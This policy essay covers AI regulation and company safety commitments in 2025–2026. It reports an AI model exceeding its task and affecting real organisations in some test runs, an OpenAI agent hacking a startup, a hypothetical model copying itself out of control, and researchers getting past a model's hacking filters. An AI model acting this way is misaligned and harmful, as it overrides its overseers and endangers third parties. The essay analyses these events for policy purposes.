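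Employing their own technical staff would let governments check what companies tell them, and Wei and colleagues consider this one of the most urgent needs. Such people can be hired. Ball, though sceptical of government regulators, acknowledges that the British and American AI institutes recruited able experts. The best evidence that a regulator's knowledge can change a rule comes from Surat's emissions market, where the pollution board tightened the cap as it learned more about factories' costs. Unlike the board, an institute that only tests models has to persuade somebody else to act on what it learns. Funding is also uncertain. Ball notes that the American office that enforces export controls on AI chips has been short of money despite support from both parties.

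The evidence is strongest for separate funding, though most of it comes from other fields. Gujarat's trial supports separate funding, but it changed other rules at the same time as it stopped factories from paying their own auditors. In medicine, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions when the manufacturer had sponsored them. AI researchers similarly depend on industry, because universities often need companies' computing power to study large models. Public computing centres and grants would reduce this dependence, but researchers would still need developers' permission to examine unreleased models.

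Industry can fund regulation without choosing the regulator, but the conditions attached to the money can still affect safety. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the review of their products. The companies did not bribe anyone or pick their own reviewers, but the regulator agreed to deadlines in return for the fees. Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. An AI testing agency could take a compulsory levy from developers more safely if the law fixed the amount and the developers had no say over how long the tests took.

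## How AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

AI developers began writing safety rules for themselves in 2023, when almost no laws required them to. In these policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, a company names a dangerous capability, describes how it will test for that capability, promises a safeguard if a model has it, and specifies who decides.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers capabilities such as significantly helping people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Staff test models for the relevant knowledge. If a model has this capability, or if the results are too unclear to rule it out, Anthropic adds filters that block dangerous answers and tightens security against theft of the model's parameters. The chief executive and the "Responsible Scaling Officer", the employee in charge of the policy, make the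 final decision. Anthropic first added these protections in May 2025.

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Twenty companies have signed a pledge based on the idea, which was introduced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they promised to publish frameworks, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below those thresholds. By late 2025, twelve had published a framework. France's Mistral and all three Chinese signatories were among the eight that had not.

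### Scoring the promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on an earlier set of eight pledges, made to the Biden administration from July 2023 onwards, based only on what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. Companies that signed in the first round generally scored higher than those that joined later. The study suggests that the pledges were closer to what the early signers were already doing, which is the same selection problem that makes treaties hard to evaluate.

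Companies scored lowest on protecting model parameters from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have good security that they prefer not to describe, but rivals have little reason to trust a promise that no outsider can check.

The companies' safety frameworks are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored zero on a criterion it didn't mention and up to 100 per cent for a detailed, firm commitment. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, OpenAI scored 33, and the median was 18. On having a dedicated executive risk officer, the median score was zero. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent,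 so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science.

These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company can score well and then ignore its policy. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without the test results its framework had promised. The model also exceeded hacking thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and the final framework, published the next month, omitted them. Scores also depend on the criteria used. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in this study but did far worse in another that counted published safety research. SaferAI, which ran this study, had also helped to write the framework that came third.

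The latest scores, in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), cover more than documents. Published in July 2026, the index gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. It also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models but had gradually reversed those bans since 2024. Mistral, which came last, objected in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add whatever controls they need. This objection is only partly convincing, because users can also remove controls.

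### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that this promise always had an exception, which at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people nonetheless took the promise to be binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

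On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. It argued mainly that the overall danger depends on what all developers do. If one stopped while the rest went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the others. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

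Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons for the change. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. According to the research organisation RAND, no one could yet provide some of the security that the most capable models might need. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the US government had instead turned towards competitiveness and growth.

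Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause. They were unhappy with the change at first but came to see it more favourably because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and began publishing a list of safety goals on which it grades itself. It also began publishing risk reports every three to six months, which cover some unreleased models and explain why it is going ahead.

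Critics such as Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding the new reports. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development and the faster race then encourages companies to loosen them further. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises worthless.

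If Anthropic's own account is right, the old policy did change its behaviour, because the company developed better filters to comply. But it could meet those requirements without a major sacrifice, and it gave up the promise before it had to make one, much as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect of states that sign undemanding treaties.

### Waiting for the others

The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on Anthropic's rivals. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

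| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all who have or will soon have one can show that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
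| Strong evidence that one has a better safeguard at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| None of the above | No specific promise to delay |

This is how a player in an assurance game would behave. The old policy was also conditional, as Williams and Freund point out, but under it Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do.

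What developers do by default, before they have evidence about each other, can decide the outcome. Suppose two developers would both prefer that both be careful. If each starts out careful and stays so until it sees the other cutting corners, neither ever has a reason to change. If each instead waits for strong evidence that the other is careful, both start out fast, and the only evidence either can find is that the other is fast. But the old default of starting out careful puts a developer at a disadvantage against a rival that prefers to race whatever anyone else does, and Anthropic may well have such rivals.

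The requirement that all relevant rivals be safe is also hard to meet. In the earlier assurance game, a developer did better by being careful only if it was at least two-thirds sure that its rival would be careful too. To be equally sure that four rivals, deciding independently, would all be careful, it would have to be about 90 per cent sure of each one. Outside inspection is one of the few ways to get that confidence.

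### What METR could see

In early 2026, the evaluation group METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. Having one outside group assess four rivals over the same period comes close to what companies need in an assurance game, where each is willing to cooperate if it is confident that the others will.

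METR then reviewed part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. Among other things, that part claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

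Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples, missing from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than public evidence had suggested. Because their conclusion rests mainly on the models' limited capability, it becomes less reassuring as models grow stronger.

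By November METR had much better access, including extensive unpublished data from Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning. METR was able to disclose that there were redactions and list the kinds of evidence that were missing.

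This access followed a September promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others did. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small, Anthropic can revoke its authority, and some of its staff have close social ties to AI companies, which METR discloses.

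Gujarat's trial partly supports this objection, since Anthropic chooses its own reviewers, as factories chose their auditors under the old rules. But METR published a critical judgement, which suggests more candour than most of Gujarat's auditors showed. Reporting a high risk just before an important release would be a harder test of METR's candour. Having a second evaluator with the same access recheck some of METR's work would also help.

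### A trust and a founders' share

A company can keep its promises to outsiders more easily if nobody inside it can profit from breaking them, and Anthropic has tried to design its ownership with this in mind. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes a company legally required to balance its shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose.

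A Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the company's board. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The seven co-founders hold, through a separate company they own, a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the other directors. Ordinary shareholders split the remaining 49.9 per cent, however many shares they buy, so investors who want faster releases cannot outvote the founders.

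*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each Anthropic founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake, which would not reduce their control. The special share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, but the trust has no expiry date.

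Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's founders can overrule the company's trust if the employees side with them. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a good general governance body than one built for AI safety. When Anthropic filed, the trust had one empty seat and four members, who were the head of a health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

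The structure protects Anthropic's leaders from impatient shareholders but not from competition. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. Even a well-intentioned board would find it hard to stop selling new models while those bills were coming due. The design also depends on the founders judging the risks well, and North would point out that they had a large part in creating it.

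### The November statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a broad coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

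Constantin (2026) notes in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories included safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. This mix shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but the signatories probably disagree about what the company should do instead.

The charges vary in strength. Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but the statement's word "quietly" hardly fits, since the company published the new policy and its reasons. Mowshowitz's reading of the filing supports the charge of racing, as does the account of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), he resigned in September, saying that the two companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. The charge about lobbying is harder to judge. The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic worked to weaken safety bills, but the company also funded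 a group that backs candidates who want stronger ones.

Anthropic answers the charge of racing with essentially the argument it made in February, that a careful company does more good at the frontier than behind it. Chief executives elsewhere partly agree, and Semafor reports that the head of Google DeepMind has also suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. The argument may be right, but a careless company could make the same argument. Outsiders can learn more from seeing a company give up an advantage by holding back, even when its rivals don't.

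### Restricted access to Mythos

Anthropic gave up sales of its strongest model when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. Its framework apparently did not require this, since the February version has no threshold for hacking ability. Williams and Freund note that this version dropped earlier references to cyber operations, perhaps because Anthropic thought such operations were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The best-known case of company restraint in 2026 therefore seems to have been a new decision rather than the fulfilment of an earlier commitment.

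The arrangement that followed restricts who can use AI for hacking instead of banning the capability. Anthropic's general-release models, such as Claude Fable 5, have safeguards against misuse for hacking, while vetted organisations and security professionals can use the Mythos models. Anthropic decides who counts as a defender unless governments intervene. In June, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Restricting access helps only until open-weight models reach similar capabilities.

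Restricting access to vetted users guards against malicious people, but other safeguards are needed because a model can misbehave even when its user is trustworthy. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of Mythos 5 by Britain's AI Security Institute, a highly trustworthy user. The institute asked the model to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

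### Plans for after a failure

Frameworks cover much of what one company will do before it releases a model, but little of what several companies would do together if something went wrong. Mengesha calls this the coordination gap. For example, a model might copy itself out of its developer's control but fail to improve itself, and no one would be sure how dangerous it was. The developer, rival laboratories, cloud providers and governments would all have to act, and they might never have discussed such a case before. Mengesha notes that the old exception in Anthropic's policy did link its conduct to that of other companies, but only by letting Anthropic relax its safeguards.

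Mengesha proposes a scenario response registry. A public authority would maintain a library of possible crises chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan listing their triggers for action, their intended responses and the resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps. For instance, two cloud companies could learn before a crisis that each expected the other to shut down a runaway model. Only the parties that needed sensitive plans would have access to them.

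Governments could discourage empty promises by offering companies with good plans lighter regulation or access to public computing power. A company could also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when its trigger was met. Someone would have to decide whether the trigger had been met, and Anthropic's experience with biological tests suggests that this could be the hardest part.

The registry is still a proposal. Mengesha acknowledges that its scenarios could miss the real crisis and that companies might file plans they could not or would not carry out. Mengesha also acknowledges that a full set of plans could create false confidence, and that industry or officials could steer the choice of scenarios to suit their own interests. The laboratory games also suggest that pledges are unreliable when the danger threshold is uncertain, and that companies should refile their plans whenever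 the evidence changes.

A small version would need only some scenarios, a few willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. Researchers could run the same simulated crisis with teams that had read one another's plans and teams that had not, then compare how quickly each group contained it.

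## National and state rules for frontier AI in practice

Until mid-2026, American developers decided for themselves when to release frontier models. The Trump administration had opposed licensing and other rules it considered burdensome (Fortune, 2026), but it changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Within three months it had ordered a review process, forced two models off the market and delayed the launch of a third. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union moved more slowly, regulating through public statutes.

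### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Officials and developers would choose those partners together. The order states that none of this authorises mandatory licensing for developing or releasing AI models.

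News reports often described the 30 days as a review before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no criteria for choosing the trusted partners and no limit on how long a model may stay with them, so in principle a model might never reach anyone else.

The 30-day window was a compromise. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump rejected that draft, saying it could stifle innovation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March, dropped his opposition once the window had shrunk, according to media reports summarized in the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

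### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong filters against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either version in the United States or abroad. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

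The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's filters. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

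Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that both the old and the new filters were extraordinarily strong.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags harmless requests from programmers more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt warning of misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research.

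Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter gave no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI's next model was ready while Fable was still unavailable. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. The US government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI complied the next day, offering GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. In its announcement, OpenAI said that this process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed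 them, including those who defend computer systems.

CAISI tested the model further, and on 7 July OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had given a green light (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August and declined to publish it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). People who attended briefings said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but defines neither clearly. It excludes open models. Axios learned that the model has to stay in a high-security environment during the 30-day review, with detailed logs of who uses it. The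 framework has no public standard for reporting incidents.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under freedom-of-information law. In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed very little (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). By early November the White House was refusing to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

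### An old power with a new use

The June controls are a clear case of conversion, in which an existing institution takes on a new purpose. Export controls exist mainly to keep sensitive goods and technical knowledge from foreign militaries and other adversaries. The Commerce Department had applied them to advanced chips, and a Biden-era rule briefly extended them to the parameters of AI models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the June order the first use of export controls to restrict access to a model.

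The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. It does not have to propose a rule, invite comments or consult other departments. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the Anthropic letter had neither undergone nor needed interagency review, S&P Global (2026) reported.

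The legal basis for this is doubtful. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable's users send questions and get answers, but never see the model's parameters or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and has said that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release. In addition, the regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from specific countries, including Russia and China, while the letter covered foreigners from every country.

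The government can argue that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because a rival can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own on the answers, a technique known as distillation. The Harvard essay calls this argument weak because people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein adds that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

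A legal power adapted to a new purpose also keeps features designed for its original one. Export law distinguishes people by nationality, so the June letter restricted a trusted foreign engineer but would have let an American criminal keep using Fable. A control limited to the model's parameters could likewise have locked out some of the Anthropic researchers best placed to fix the filters. Export rules also exempt software that is already widely available, so they are poorly suited to open-weight models.

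### Speed and its price

Conversion let the Commerce Department act three days after Fable's release, whereas a new statute would have taken years. A model that gave ordinary criminals the abilities of Mythos could do great damage in a week, and a government that had to wait for a law would be unable to respond in time. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, attacks the policy in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* but accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

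The episode also shows that a government can be willing to stop a leading AI developer's product despite the drawbacks. The US government did so within days of learning about a possible flaw. But it had reason to settle quickly, since a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American industry.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that any workable mandatory system would first need a government benchmark for dangerous abilities. If so, the executive order could also be a first step toward a stronger system, despite its promise not to require licences.

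Critics on the left and right make similar complaints. The Center for American Progress argues that the June controls turned a voluntary framework into licensing without a statute, and that secrecy would make favouritism easy. It imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not its Democratic counterpart. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, opposes requiring approval for AI models as the US does for drugs, but thinks the present arrangement may be worse because a drug regulator has to give technical reasons and hear appeals. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had also called the order involuntary licensing in practice.

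The White House replies that companies decide when to release their models. That is formally true, but Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not come forward. A voluntary programme with a threat behind it can still be good policy. Peer review among American nuclear plants worked partly because a regulator could shut plants down. However, the nuclear regulator had published rules, so plant managers could find out what they had to fix.

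The lack of a standard weakens developers' incentive to be safe. In the race model, no penalty can make care the better choice if careful and careless developers are equally likely to receive it. Anthropic had tested Fable's filters for thousands of hours, with help from the American and British governments, and still lost the model for 18 days over a technique that it says gave users nothing new. OpenAI also had no published threshold to aim for. Companies could conclude from this that they should stay on good terms with officials, which doesn't necessarily make models safer.

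Industry's response fits this reading. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), citing Politico, reports that trade groups wanted a formal process but hesitated to ask for one because doing so might bring controls on them. One adviser to frontier developers said it felt "like they're walking on eggshells a little bit".

### Capture in the other direction

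Regulatory capture explains little of what happened in June. Carpenter and Moss count a policy as capture only if the industry's own actions moved it towards the industry's interest. Here the government withdrew one leading company's best product despite its public objections and delayed another's. Amazon supplied the report that started these events and sells AI services, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and stood to lose money. Kessler would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, but insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

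The framework is a better candidate for capture. Industry pressure probably helped to shorten the review period, and three leading developers saw a draft, while Fortune (2026) reports that much of the industry does not know what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, emphasises that the big companies have read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out. Just Security expects large firms with access to the White House to gain more by influencing how officials use their discretion than from comprehensive legislation. This could amount to weak capture, but nobody can apply the test properly because the framework is not public.

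The opposite danger is that officials use their power over releases to control the industry. In February the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of power. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated when Commerce issued the June letter. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities.

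None of this proves that the June controls were retaliation. The administration's allies deny it, and the quick settlement and the request to OpenAI suggest a wider concern about hacking. But a published threshold, applied to every model that crosses it, would have let outsiders tell whether the controls were imposed for security or political reasons.

The two dangers can also make each other worse, since a company whose next release depends on an official's goodwill has a strong reason to court that official. Londoño, the Center for American Progress and Anthropic all want Congress to define the power in a statute, but they would probably disagree about what it should say. The Center would allow temporary restrictions subject to disclosure, court review and possible override by Congress, while Londoño wants rules confined to significant risks. DW reported in *US floats AI 'kill switch' to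 stop rogue AI models* (2026) that a Democrat and a Republican introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, after an OpenAI agent being tested had hacked a technology startup.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law written for frontier developers. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The companies must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.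 The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. New York has already opened registration for the developers the act covers. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, also resembles California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, which no other state requires.

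| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for new models, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
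| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three states show both the benefit and the risk of an early choice. New York altered its bill to match California's, and Illinois started from a similar text, so developers face something close to one national standard without any act of Congress. But if California's basic design is wrong, all three states have made the same mistake. Illinois's audits are an example of layering. California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, but once the reporting duties were law elsewhere, Illinois could add audits to them.

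### Enforcing a company's own promises

Under SB 53, each developer decides which abilities are too dangerous and which safeguards are good enough. It must write these decisions into its frontier safety framework, and it breaks the law if it doesn't follow them. AI companies created these frameworks as voluntary policies, and the state has now made them compulsory.

This spares legislators from guessing which tests will make sense in two years, and it bars developers from ignoring their own frameworks, as xAI appeared to do with Grok 4. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that claims to have run a test it skipped faces legal liability.

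The law's obvious weakness is that each company decides how much to promise. A company may change its framework at any time if it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, and the law gave the state no way to hold the company to the earlier version. Making promises enforceable also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored were already vague, even though companies faced no fine for breaking them at the time.

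The first public dispute over the law began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI answered that it had meant the safeguards to apply only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The main question was what OpenAI had meant, because the law has no standard of its own under which a regulator could have asked whether the model was safe to release.

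Fines alone are unlikely to change companies' behaviour much. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. For a company with revenue of $20 billion it is 0.005 per cent, while the European maximum would be $600 million. A month's delay to a frontier model could easily cost a large developer more than California's maximum, so the fine alone would not make the delay worthwhile financially, even if the developer were certain to be caught. Bad publicity and evidence for later lawsuits are probably stronger deterrents.

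The reporting duty has gaps too. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring is reportable only if it occurs outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In September Axios reported that state laws do not capture "what was seen with Hugging Face", apparently a reference to the July hack of the startup by OpenAI's agent. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, and regulators of catastrophic AI risk have even more reason to collect reports of them, since catastrophes are too rare to learn from.

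### Washington against the states

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration then tried other ways to limit those laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list those it considered too onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress four pages of recommendations for a national AI framework.

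There is a reasonable case for a single national rule. A developer releases one model to the whole country, so the strictest state can end up setting policy for the rest, and fifty sets of definitions would mainly help companies with large legal departments. The case is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, because the main duties apply to only a few rich companies and the three state laws are already similar.

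An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs an act of Congress or a win in court. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described Congress as frozen on AI with the elections approaching. The state laws were still standing in December. But the threat of a lawsuit or a loss of funding may lead a legislator to settle for a weaker bill before any court rules.

The June order does not mention state laws, although the law firm Lathrop GPM reads it as building on the December order. The administration's campaign against these laws would be easier to justify if it offered a federal standard that achieved the same things. Its framework covers some of the same models, but the public cannot read it, and it does not replace state requirements to publish safety policies or protect whistleblowers.

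### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of models that pose a systemic risk must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

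These duties are broad, so independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet them. Companies that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while others must satisfy the regulator in some other way. Under the safety chapter, every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. As in California, the developer writes its own safety framework, but the AI Office receives it and can question its contents.

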